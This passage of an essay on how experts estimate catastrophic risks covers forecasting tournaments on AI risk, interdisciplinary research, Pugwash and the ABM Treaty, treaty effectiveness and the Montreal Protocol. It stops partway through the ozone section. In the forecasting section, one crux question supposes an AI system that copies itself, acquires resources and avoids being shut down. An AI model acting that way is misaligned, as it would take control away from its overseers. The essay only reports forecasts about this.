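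Participants often blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the discussion covered far too many questions. Another participant replied there that the people worried about AI were the ones who knew it only superficially. Others recalled being on teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and waiting a week or more for answers to written comments. A research group whose members work near each other for five years might do better.

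The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

The forecasts may also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger accepts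 that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The gap between the two groups' forecasts is therefore better evidence than the size of either forecast.

Both groups nevertheless gave similar answers about what to do. Hadshar reports that experts and superforecasters would both give AI the largest share of an extra 10,000 dollars or of 100 new researchers. But when participants divided 50 billion dollars in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, superforecasters in the survey after the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second. A government deciding where to spend a little more money might not need the two groups to agree on a probability.

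### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second attempt, in April and May 2023, that dealt with most of the complaints about the format. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

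The participants discussed existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard when some people live in remote places, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The worried group replied that survival also requires many things to go right. They argued that progress was fast, companies had incentives to be careless, and nobody knew how to make sure that a very capable system would pursue the goals its makers intended. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's case well.

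Even so, the sceptics' median rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of the attention governments and the public were starting to give AI, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

The search for cruxes went little better. A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change the estimate a lot. For example, a worried participant might put the risk at 25 percent and see a 20 percent chance of a reassuring event by 2030. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the original 25 percent.

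The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect a greater than one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1 percent.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the best. The question expected to bring the two sides closest was whether an independent testing group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

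Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave an 88 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90 percent. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

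The two groups based their dates on different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither assumption belongs to any one discipline, so adding an expert from another discipline might not resolve the dispute.

Opponents sometimes change their views more than the AI forecasters did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had carried out joint studies with people they disagreed with. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent said it was complicated. Several had learned under what conditions each side's theory held. Many of these scholars had the advantage of being able to run an experiment together, whereas the AI forecasters could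 only argue about events that have not happened.

### Who has been right so far

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
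|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

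The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast 4.50 dollars and the experts 3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' only for AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

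Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, so expertise of some kind clearly helped. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-run risks were, so the experts' better record on AI doesn't establish that their extinction estimate is right. Both sides in the 2023 follow-up expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. Still, the sceptics' later dates depend partly on their assumption that change is slow, and the AI results count somewhat against it.

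Combining forecasts worked better than trying to change forecasters' minds. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between an average student and one in the top sixth of the class. Errors in different directions cancel out, so the forecasters need to be varied but don't need to agree.

Discussion can still improve accuracy. In the intelligence agencies' earlier contest, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and working in a team improved their forecasts. That is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything from the 2022 tournament, which had no control group of experts who never interacted with superforecasters. But the earlier volunteers were forecasting near-term political and economic events and soon learned whether they had been right, which gave them practice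 that nobody studying extinction gets.

### How structured elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation, which some of the Cambridge centre's workshops used, takes several forms, but a common procedure has five steps:

1. The organiser turns a vague worry into a question with a definite answer, such as how many people a given virus will infect by a given date.
2. Each expert studies the same evidence and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. Thinking about both extremes first makes people less overconfident.
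3. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Sometimes they find that they had understood the question differently.
4. Each expert revises the answer in private, with no obligation to agree.
5. The facilitator combines the final answers.

How organisers combine experts' answers can matter as much as which experts they choose. At the start of the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe from AI was 0.10 percent, but their mean was 0.54 percent because a few people gave much higher numbers. An official could report either figure as "the sceptics' view". Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This would probably have changed little in the tournament, where short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

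A single combined figure also hides how much the experts don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and several faces that nobody has seen. If as many as four faces in total could have stars, the chance of rolling one is at least one in six and at most four in six. An official who sees both numbers can tell that the main problem is ignorance, which more research might reduce.

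### Horizon scans and a list that can be checked

Horizon scanning uses a similar procedure to find new dangers or opportunities. Participants ask their colleagues for developments that few people have noticed, and send in short descriptions. Everyone privately scores the whole list for novelty and importance, and the organisers keep the highest-scoring items. Before the meeting, participants research issues that others proposed, so that the proposer is not the only person who has checked the facts. The group then discusses each issue, and everyone privately scores the list again. The 2017 scan of biological engineering that Cambridge's centre helped to run broadly followed this procedure.

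The first global scan for nature conservation, in 2009, picked 15 issues that were then little known. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) looked at what had become of them in scientific papers and the news. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and meat grown without animals. Six had produced moderate effects, one had produced a small effect, and three had not emerged.

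This is a respectable result for a list of obscure subjects. However, some of the people who made the list also judged it, and the tally leaves out important developments that the scan missed. Testing whether mixing disciplines helps would also require a comparison list made in 2009 by ecologists alone, and nobody asked for one.

The case for mixing disciplines at this stage therefore depends partly on how particular discoveries were made. The group that warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 needed immunologists and ecologists as well as people who build cells, because the danger is how the cells might affect other organisms. This example and the estimates of famine after a nuclear war are good evidence that a narrow group can overlook a danger. They are weaker evidence of how often mixing helps, because people seldom write papers about mixed groups that found nothing.

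### Studies of research in general

There is far more data on ordinary science. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) compared the pairs of journals cited together in 17.9 million papers with the pairs expected by chance. Papers that drew mostly on conventional pairs, with a few unusual ones added, were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7 percent more likely than lone authors to add unusual pairs to conventional ones.

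Shi and Evans found in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023) that surprising, influential work often came from researchers who took on a problem from a distant discipline and published for the people working on it. A researcher can therefore combine disciplines by crossing into another field, without assembling a large interdisciplinary team.

Citation counts don't measure whether work is true. Scientists cite a paper because it is useful, famous or provocative, or because they want to attack it, and large fields produce more citations than small ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared published experiments that other researchers had tried to repeat. Experiments that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that replicated, and only 12 percent of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Researchers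 could cite a striking claim about extinction for decades with no experiment to correct it.

Funding decisions may also distort the comparison. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) studied 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the more widely a proposal ranged across disciplines, the less likely it was to be funded. The data cannot show whether reviewers are prejudiced against such work or the proposals are weaker on average. If reviewers do hold interdisciplinary proposals to a higher standard, those that get funded will be unusually good, and their citations will make mixing disciplines look more productive than it is.

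### The argument for small specialist teams

Defenders of specialist teams can cite equally large studies. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it had built on, as if it had made that work unnecessary. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams mostly developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same person's work in teams of different sizes.

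Small teams are not necessarily specialist teams, and this measure also relies on citations. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with specialisation. Across millions of papers and patents, it finds that the further researchers moved from their earlier subjects, the less impact their new work had, including when scientists turned to Covid-19. People who join an existential risk project from another field may also produce work with less impact, at least for the first few years.

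Specialists can also argue, without relying on citations, that noticing an error in a crop model takes someone who is good at crop science. A team with one person from each discipline has nobody who can check each member's work. In both complaints about machine learning in the 2022 tournament, the participant thought that people on the other side lacked the depth to judge the arguments, and four months of discussion could not give them that depth.

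The evidence for mixing disciplines is strongest for listing dangers and tracing how one leads to another. Pooling separate judgements improves accuracy more reliably than talking until people agree, but there is no good evidence that either method produces a correct probability of extinction. A sensible project might therefore have a mixed group choose the questions, let specialists build and criticise each model, and then have the group check the results passed from one model to another. Its final estimates should include the range of disagreement, since officials may be able to choose a precaution that both sides would accept.

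## Do scientists' networks change what governments do?

An accurate estimate of a danger makes people safer only if someone with power acts on it. People who believe that scientists can persuade governments to act usually cite the Pugwash Conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together from 1957, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the two governments limited missile defences. The American scientists clearly changed some Soviet colleagues' minds, but it is much less certain that those colleagues changed the Soviet government's policy.

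### How Pugwash began and worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and nine others. They warned that such bombs put humanity's future in doubt and urged scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet.

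Scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. The organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, records 22 scientists from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviets. The 22 included a law professor and a psychiatrist. A 23rd participant, the physicist Eric Burhop, was left out of the official count by the organisers because his left-wing politics might have made the meeting look partisan.

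According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), Pugwash aimed to influence governments, give scientists a way to communicate and educate the public. A committee chose whom to invite. Participants came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and spoke in private, but the organisers published a statement after each conference. Diplomats use the term Track II dialogue for unofficial talks like these, between experts from rival states who can carry ideas back to their governments.

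Many participants had close ties to those governments. Jerome Wiesner, an engineering professor, became President Kennedy's science adviser. Soviet delegates came largely from the Academy of Sciences, a state body. By 1962 a conference could draw 175 people, and heads of state were sending messages of support.

Eaton was a difficult patron because he was more outspoken than the scientists, whereas critics of industry funding usually worry that it will make researchers more timid. He compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television and pressed the scientists to endorse a Soviet disarmament proposal. They declined, and in 1960 the American organisers wrote to newspapers to say that the conferences were not his. After that, the host country's science academy usually paid for each conference. This freed Pugwash from a controversial businessman but made it more dependent on institutions close to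 governments.

Pugwash participants varied less in discipline than in nationality. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of its American leaders, argued in 1965 against bringing in more social scientists because he thought the group's strength came from the outlook natural scientists shared. Pugwash's record is therefore better evidence about contact between countries, and between academia and government, than about interdisciplinary research.

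### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile is meant to destroy an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing these defences, but some American scientists concluded that they could make war more likely.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The victim could still fire 100 back, which should be enough to deter the attack. If each side then builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads, whoever strikes first may escape retaliation, so in a crisis each government has a reason to attack before the other does. Strategists call this a loss of crisis stability.

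A government could respond by building more weapons. If it doubled its arsenal to 2,000 weapons and an attack still destroyed nine tenths of them, 200 would survive and 100 would get through the defence. But its rival would have the same reason to double its own arsenal, so the defences would intensify the arms race as well as make a crisis more dangerous.

Adler found that the American government had already adopted this idea from American strategists, so it didn't need to hear the argument from Pugwash. Participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960 included Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 (Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). If Pugwash made a difference to the treaty, it probably did so by influencing the Soviet government.

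### How the argument reached Moscow

Supporters of Track II dialogue make six main claims about what it can achieve. The ABM Treaty is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

| Claim about the talks | Evidence from the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|
| They produce new policy ideas | None, since the Americans arrived with the argument |
| They change what participants want | Strong |
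| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak, but favourable |
| Participants then change their governments' policy | Weak, but favourable |
| They spread information and build trust | Strong for trust between scientists; none for governments exchanging information |
| They produce solutions that leave both countries better off | Weak, but favourable |

Soviet participants did not at first accept that limiting defences would preserve each side's ability to retaliate, and the Americans had to work hard to persuade them (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it expected an attack, so a theory built on retaliation would have been unfamiliar.

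The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. This is unusually direct evidence that conversation changed an influential person's mind, although the sources on his views are not entirely consistent and few records survive of what other Soviet delegates thought.

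He might have come to the same view without Pugwash. Some Soviet citizens, including some who never attended a conference, turned against missile defence after reading American arguments and thinking for themselves, though they seem to have been unusually independent. American articles discussed American interests, whereas an American scientist at Pugwash could explain why limits would benefit the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again at the next meeting. A smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash gave scientists more time for this. Before 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost no opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

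The next link is weaker. For his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gained access to the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He found that Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional connections to the small group around Leonid Brezhnev that made the decision. Soviet leaders also took notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. Later that year, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group.

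The leaders therefore had several ways to hear the argument, but there is very little evidence that a scientist put it to them directly. This is only weak evidence against the scientists' influence, because much of the advice Soviet leaders received on arms control remains secret. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure make Pugwash difficult to research.

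In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, reported to the Academy on Pugwash's first fifteen years. According to Evangelista, the archived report lists six agreements that Millionshchikov thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention.

But Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so his report deserves as much caution as a university's account of its own impact. It is better evidence of what a well-placed Soviet scientist thought would impress his superiors than of why they signed six agreements.

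By the time of the treaty, Soviet officials were themselves giving the strategic argument as a reason to limit missile defences, so they had evidently understood it. They may also have believed it, or just used the Americans' language to show they were ready to negotiate.

### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders had several reasons, unrelated to Pugwash, to want arms limits. The arms race was expensive, and Evangelista quotes Nikita Khrushchev's 1960 remark that missiles "are not cucumbers", since nobody can eat them. Memories of the Second World War made Soviet leaders fear another war. Soviet and American nuclear forces had also become roughly equal, which made limits easier for both countries to accept. Brezhnev and his prime minister wanted some kind of arms-control agreement to improve relations with the United States.

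The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet leaders gave up missile defence because they doubted it would work. Soviet projects had gone badly. If every technical adviser told the leaders that an effective defence was impossible, they had little to lose by giving it up, whether or not they thought it would be destabilising. If some advisers were still optimistic, the leaders were giving up something they thought might work, and the scientists' warning could have persuaded them. Evangelista favours the second account, but the surviving evidence fits either.

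If the two accounts are equally likely, the chance that Pugwash was decisive must be lower than one half, because even under the second account Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from American officials before and during the negotiations. It is reasonable to conclude that Pugwash made an agreement somewhat more likely when the leaders already leaned towards one.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers another explanation for the ABM Treaty's success. Supporters of arms control may want disarmament, stability or an advantage over the rival, and on this account the treaty succeeded because its creators managed to serve all three purposes at once. The scientists' theory of stability could then have helped to build the coalition without being the reason most of its members joined.

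The case does little to settle whether experts can change what states want, because the balance of power was changing while the scientists were making their argument.

### The test ban of 1963

It is also hard to tell how much scientists' networks contributed to the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Fallout was an early subject at Pugwash, and according to the organisation's own history, its meetings helped lay the groundwork for the ban. John Krige, a historian who contributed to the review by Evangelista and colleagues, points out that the US State Department, in its own history, links the treaty to public attention to fallout.

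Public attention to fallout began with the accident at the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, three years before the first Pugwash conference. Scientists did much to inform the public about it, but many did so through newspapers and campaigns rather than private meetings with Soviet colleagues. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued to test weapons underground.

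### What the treaty changed

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a launch site for long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty prevented both countries from building the nationwide defences that the scientists had feared.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably had little direct effect on the danger of nuclear war. By then the Soviet government doubted that a useful defence was possible in the near future, and the United States had no plan to build one against a full-scale Soviet attack. The treaty also did not stop the arms race, as the Soviet stockpile continued to grow quickly. It may have done more good indirectly. Together with an agreement on offensive weapons signed at the same time, it improved relations and gave later negotiators a starting point.

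The scientists' advice was sensible when they gave it, even if the precaution later turned out to be unnecessary. In the mid-1960s nobody could be sure that missile defence would fail, and even a defence that only seemed to work might have frightened the other side into building more weapons.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could build missile defences. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty that banned American and Russian ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. None of the three ended because governments lacked scientific advice about nuclear war.

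Repeating what Pugwash did in the 1960s would be hard. Evangelista asked in 2023 whether anyone could trust Russia to keep agreements after its invasion of Ukraine, and whether bringing in China would make negotiations too difficult. American and Chinese scientists already have far more contact than Americans and Soviets had in 1957, so another meeting is less likely to bring something new. It is also unclear whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that some Soviet scientists had.

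### State control of the delegates

A private dialogue is less useful if governments control what the participants say. The Chinese Communist Party chose its Pugwash delegates mainly for political reliability, told them what to say and questioned them when they returned. One historian of China's participation argues that the government used Pugwash to hide its nuclear ambitions, and China withdrew after testing its first bomb in 1964. Krige objects that there is no evidence that the other participants were fooled.

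Soviet authorities controlled the Czechoslovak delegation too. In 1969 Czechoslovak members begged the organisers not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country. The organisers refused, and Czechoslovakia's participation soon ended.

Western scientists had more freedom but were not independent critics. Krige says that nobody needed to tell Wiesner what to say, because he could be relied upon to present the views of official Washington. In the early 1960s the State Department also forbade members of a government advisory board to pursue talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name.

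State involvement also had an advantage. The Soviet government watched Pugwash closely because it hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, which exposed it to American ideas. Dissident delegates could have spoken more freely, but Brezhnev would have had little reason to listen to them. The most useful participants were probably people their government trusted but could not completely control.

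Pugwash's closeness to governments may also have narrowed its discussions. It became more acceptable to them partly by moving towards what they already believed. Japanese members wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and criticised the theory that the weapons keep the peace by deterring attack. By the 1960s, American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point, which some Japanese members saw as a betrayal of the 1955 manifesto.

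### The trouble with a famous success

People study Pugwash because it is famous, and it is famous partly because governments signed treaties that its members wanted. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable: choosing cases by their outcome, which can make scientists' networks look more influential than they are. By September 2002 Pugwash had held more than 275 meetings, attended by over 4,000 people. Most of those meetings are not credited with a treaty, and many other Track II dialogues have had no obvious effect.

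One defence of studying the best case is that a few successes may account for nearly all the good such talks do. If one dialogue in a hundred helps to prevent a nuclear war, all hundred may be worth holding. The best case can then show how much a dialogue might achieve and how, but not whether the success rate is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, which a funder would also need to know.

Kubbig (1998), drawing on sources that nobody had examined systematically before, also found that the conferences were important as a forum but had limits. Even the favourable evidence depends heavily on conditions that a new dialogue might lack: frequent contact over several years, participants with access to leaders, and leaders who already had other reasons to agree.

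### What policymakers say about their own influence

Researchers can ask officials how expert ideas reach them instead of starting from a famous treaty. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose work covered the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others came from campaign groups, charities and companies. The researchers began with people they trusted and asked them to suggest others. They held the interviews in late 2019 and 2020, and each lasted 30 to 80 minutes.

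Nathan and Hyams labelled the ideas in each transcript, then grouped the labels into themes as patterns appeared. They identified four.

The first was scepticism about existing safeguards. In early 2020, a UN health security official said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several interviewees thought that governments would act only after a disaster. An adviser had predicted in late 2019 that the world would treat pandemics the way the United States had treated terrorism before September 2001.

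The second theme was realism about politics. Interviewees described governments that put their own citizens first and agencies that competed for budgets. They also saw causes other than power. One thought legislators, like single parents with three jobs, were too busy to think about the distant future.

Several interviewees said that individuals could influence policy, especially by choosing the right words before politicians had taken sides. One had persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, and the change sent a significant amount of money to research on ethics. According to this interviewee, the member of Congress did not really understand or care about the issue. Another thought that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders and that a duller term from ordinary risk management would work better.

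The fourth theme was governance outside government. Interviewees saw promise in professional standards, conditions on research funding, and new bodies that would bring scientists and regulators together. Some complained that officials defer too much to technical experts, who may overestimate their understanding of policy.

The story of the congressional aide is a rare example of an expert's argument changing an official decision. But it does not show that the research made anyone safer, and the only account of it comes from the person who claimed the success. People who make a career of influencing policy are likely to believe that it can be influenced. Nathan and Hyams did not check what happened after the conversations their interviewees described, and they acknowledge that 16 interviews cannot support general claims about policymakers.

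The interviews are more useful as evidence of where experts think they can help. When Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles and opportunities by level, they listed opportunities for individuals and institutions but none at the highest level, where the obstacles were economic and strategic competition between states. This fits the view that a well-placed expert can influence a budget item more easily than an arms race. Nathan and Hyams also draw a lesson from climate policy, where many leaders accept the science but still do not act decisively.

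### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Persuading a government to sign a treaty is not enough if the treaty then changes nothing. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a synthesis that they and their colleagues made of 224 studies measuring treaties' effects. They converted the results to a common statistical scale so that they could compare, for example, a treaty's effect on trade with another's effect on child labour. Only 82 of the studies reported enough detail for the main statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

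Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters or the sea. Some treaties may have done harm. After joining the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, countries tended to have more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties to gain diplomatic credit.

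The team then looked at four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Outside trade and finance, treaties seemed to work better if they provided for enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. This supports critics who think incentives matter more than information. Experts can help with inspections, but they have no power to impose penalties.

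Two other results are more encouraging for advocates of dialogue. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than after a treaty had become law. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves, with their meetings and publicity, may change behaviour more than the legal obligations do. Alternatively, governments may sign once they have already started to change, in which case neither the negotiations nor the law caused all of the change.

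The synthesis provides little direct evidence about cooperation with experts, because it did not compare treaties designed with scientists' help to those designed without it. It also covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty and most other nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The absence of a measurable effect does not prove that there was none, particularly for security treaties, whose greatest benefit may be preventing a war.

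A category average can also obscure a treaty that worked. Environmental treaties as a group showed no measurable effect, yet many people regard the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as the most successful environmental treaty ever signed.

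## The ozone treaty: did industry help or only follow?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol dealt with a global danger from technology, and scientists have measured how that danger has changed since. The ozone layer shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying it.

Ozone loss was not clearly an extinction risk. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues call it existential in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, but the harms they describe are mainly skin cancer, cataracts, weakened immunity and damage to crops and ecosystems. In 1989 the treaty's experts estimated that each 1 percent of ozone lost would raise the rate of the more common skin cancers by 3 percent and blind another 100,000 people. They thought high latitudes might lose up to 12 percent of their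 ozone by about 2050, which at that rate would mean roughly a third more of these cancers.

### From a warning to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could seriously deplete the ozone layer. The chemicals are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up.

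Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC sprays, and consumers in North America and Scandinavia responded. The United States, Canada, Sweden and several other countries then banned or restricted the sprays. Companies resisted wider controls. In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the industry each published a cost-benefit study of controls, and the two reached opposite conclusions, according to TEAP (2007), the treaty technology panel's history of its own work.

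The boycott and the bans had a large effect, but producers undid much of it. Andersen and colleagues report that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, which had been growing steadily, stayed level from 1975 to 1984. Sales for sprays kept falling, but producers made up the loss by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronic parts. Emissions rose quickly again from 1985.

In 1985 three British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. That year governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, agreed on 16 September 1987, committed industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. Negotiators accepted this before scientists had settled what caused the hole. They relied mainly on an international scientific assessment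 and on workshops about possible substitutes.

### DuPont changes its position

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then cut back this research after 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely.

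In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. By then the ozone hole was public knowledge, and American regulators had agreed, in settling a lawsuit, to decide by late 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further. American producers feared rules at home that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind both.

DuPont supported limiting CFCs before it agreed to stop making them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA, the American space agency, reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

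The new evidence probably explains the timing of DuPont's decision, since neither the price of substitutes nor the terms of the treaty changed in those three weeks. But DuPont could afford the decision because the treaty was already going to eliminate half of the market, and the company could expect to sell more expensive replacements once its competitors also had to stop making CFCs.

### Engineers who judged their own industries

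The protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Three panels now do this work. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), assesses whether industries can manage without a chemical, how soon and at what cost.

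Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme, set up the panels before governments had approved them. He let the technology panel recruit heavily from companies because engineers knew about substitutes that had not yet appeared in any journal. By 2007, more than 900 experts from about 65 countries had taken part. About 47 percent of contributors came from industry, 23 percent from government and 9 percent from universities.

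Each of the panel's committees covered an industry that used the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foam or fire protection. CFC producers could not join in 1989 and 1990. The organisers invited them later, when the producers had come to support further cuts and were developing alternatives.

This arrangement gave the seats to people with a reason to find substitutes. Manufacturers that washed circuit boards in CFCs could use any other method that produced clean boards. Some electronics companies switched to water-based cleaners, and others changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The CFC producers earned nothing from either solution, so they would have had little reason to propose it.

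In the panels' first assessments, in 1989, the scientists reported that atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the following century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. The engineers reported that industry could cut the five CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. Governments could see from the two reports that halving production was too little and that they could ask for much more. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

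In May 1989, before the panels had reported, many governments had already declared that they wanted to end CFC production by 2000. The engineers' panel therefore probably doesn't deserve full credit for the London decision, even though the dates match well. Its report may have mattered mostly because it made the goal hard to dismiss as impractical.

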